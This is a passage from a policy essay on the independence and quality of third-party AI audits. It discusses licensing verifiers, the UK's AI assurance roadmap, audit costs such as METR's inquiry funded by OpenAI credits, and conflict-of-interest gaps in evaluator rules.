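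The coalition expects reputation to keep auditors honest, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But Andersen risked one of the best reputations in its profession when it approved those books, so the example also supports the conclusion that reputation doesn't keep auditors honest.

California's registry could make it easier to bar a dishonest auditor, but it could also do harm if its definition of an "AI audit" is too broad. Hospital researchers exposed the weaknesses of the sepsis model, and academics and students found most of New York's missing audits. A registry should leave room for researchers who don't sell audits.

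Supporters of verification organisations want them to compete in a market. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI companies meet them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Competition could lower prices and improve methods. But if the company picks the verifier, competition also rewards leniency, and the legal benefits make a favourable verdict more valuable. A licence helps only if the state looks for lenient verifiers, for example through back-checks like Gujarat's, and revokes their licences.

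### Britain's choice between people, processes and firms

The UK government has treated the problem mainly as one of quality. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, employing an estimated 12,500 people, but acknowledges that the quality of what they sell is unclear. The roadmap considers three ways to improve quality and leaves the certification of AI products out of scope.

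Certifying people would give individual assessors a qualification, or a place on a professional register if they met a set standard. Certifying a process would put a quality mark on a procedure, such as a bias audit. Accrediting a firm would confirm that it can do the work competently, impartially and consistently.

The department chose to start with people, and its case against certifying processes is persuasive. Assurance firms often combine methods to suit each client, and a quality mark could suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, it takes six months to a year on average, and an AI model may be out of date by then. Many firms have also found the scheme too expensive.

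The department thinks accrediting firms is promising but premature, because few suitable standards exist. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. Such a certificate covers how a company runs its AI work, so it would not have revealed the sepsis model's low sensitivity. Singapore has already begun to accredit testing firms.

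Training and registering assessors makes sense as a first step, because every other arrangement depends on their competence. In the sepsis case, a good assessor would ask whether the model predicted sepsis before the doctor did. But incompetence does not explain why Gujarat's auditors reported figures just under the limit, and certifying assessors' skill does nothing about a client who wants a particular answer. A professional register might help if its rules covered conflicts of interest and the body running it could remove people who broke them.

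The roadmap doesn't change who chooses or pays the assessor. Assurance firms report that limited access to information is a common obstacle, and the roadmap includes a promise to work out what information they need and how the government could help them get it.

The government that wrote the roadmap left office in 2026, but by June the planned consortium was under way. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the trade association techUK, reports that BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium's work on professional standards, and that techUK leads the industry advisory group. Both have useful expertise, but BCS may later certify assessors, and techUK represents firms that assessors will judge. Patients and job applicants need a say in the standards too.

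### Cost, scarce expertise and capture

Outside assessment can fail even with a well-chosen tester. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out eight conditions for making it effective. The center warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives New York's hiring law as an example of a scope too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

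These warnings apply to most of the proposals because the proposals deal more with the auditor than with what the audit covers. A clearinghouse could assign an independent auditor to the sepsis model and still let Epic choose the definition of sepsis. Whoever assigns the auditor should therefore also control the audit's scope, or at least require the auditor to justify that scope to the hospitals that rely on the result.

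Cost limits who can do the work. Stan reports that METR's inquiry into the 2026 hack of Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. The Transparency Coalition describes the hack as an attack by OpenAI, so the inquiry depended on help from a company whose conduct was in question. A common fund could pay such a bill without raising doubts about whether METR went easy on OpenAI, though the free credits don't prove that it did. For a small developer, an audit at a similar price could cost more than the product.

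British assurance firms told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that they struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and governance. This shortage of expertise limits random assignment. Gujarat had enough auditors to cover hundreds of similar plants, but perhaps only two or three teams can judge a frontier developer's safety case, and some of them may have worked for that developer before. A rule that excluded everyone with past ties to the industry could leave no qualified testers.

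Critics reply that this is how an industry captures its evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions, misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. He also considers AEF-1 weak on family ties and friendships, and says it allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives a hypothetical example in which an evaluator assesses his sister's company while she offers him a job at four times his salary.

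The example shows what the rules could permit, not that a real evaluator has changed a finding for such a reason. Most of the gaps still seem worth closing, because disclosing a job offer or a donor's shares takes little effort. The White House Accord does even less than these rules, since it doesn't define independence.

Bak-Coleman also objects that a developer can influence an evaluator who hopes to be invited back. Having a clearinghouse assign evaluators would largely remove that pressure, because the developer would no longer control the next invitation. Paying evaluators centrally would mean they no longer depended on the developer for their fee. Neither change would stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company. Banning evaluators from joining a developer for a year or two after assessing it would help, but would also make it harder to recruit the few people who can do the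 work.
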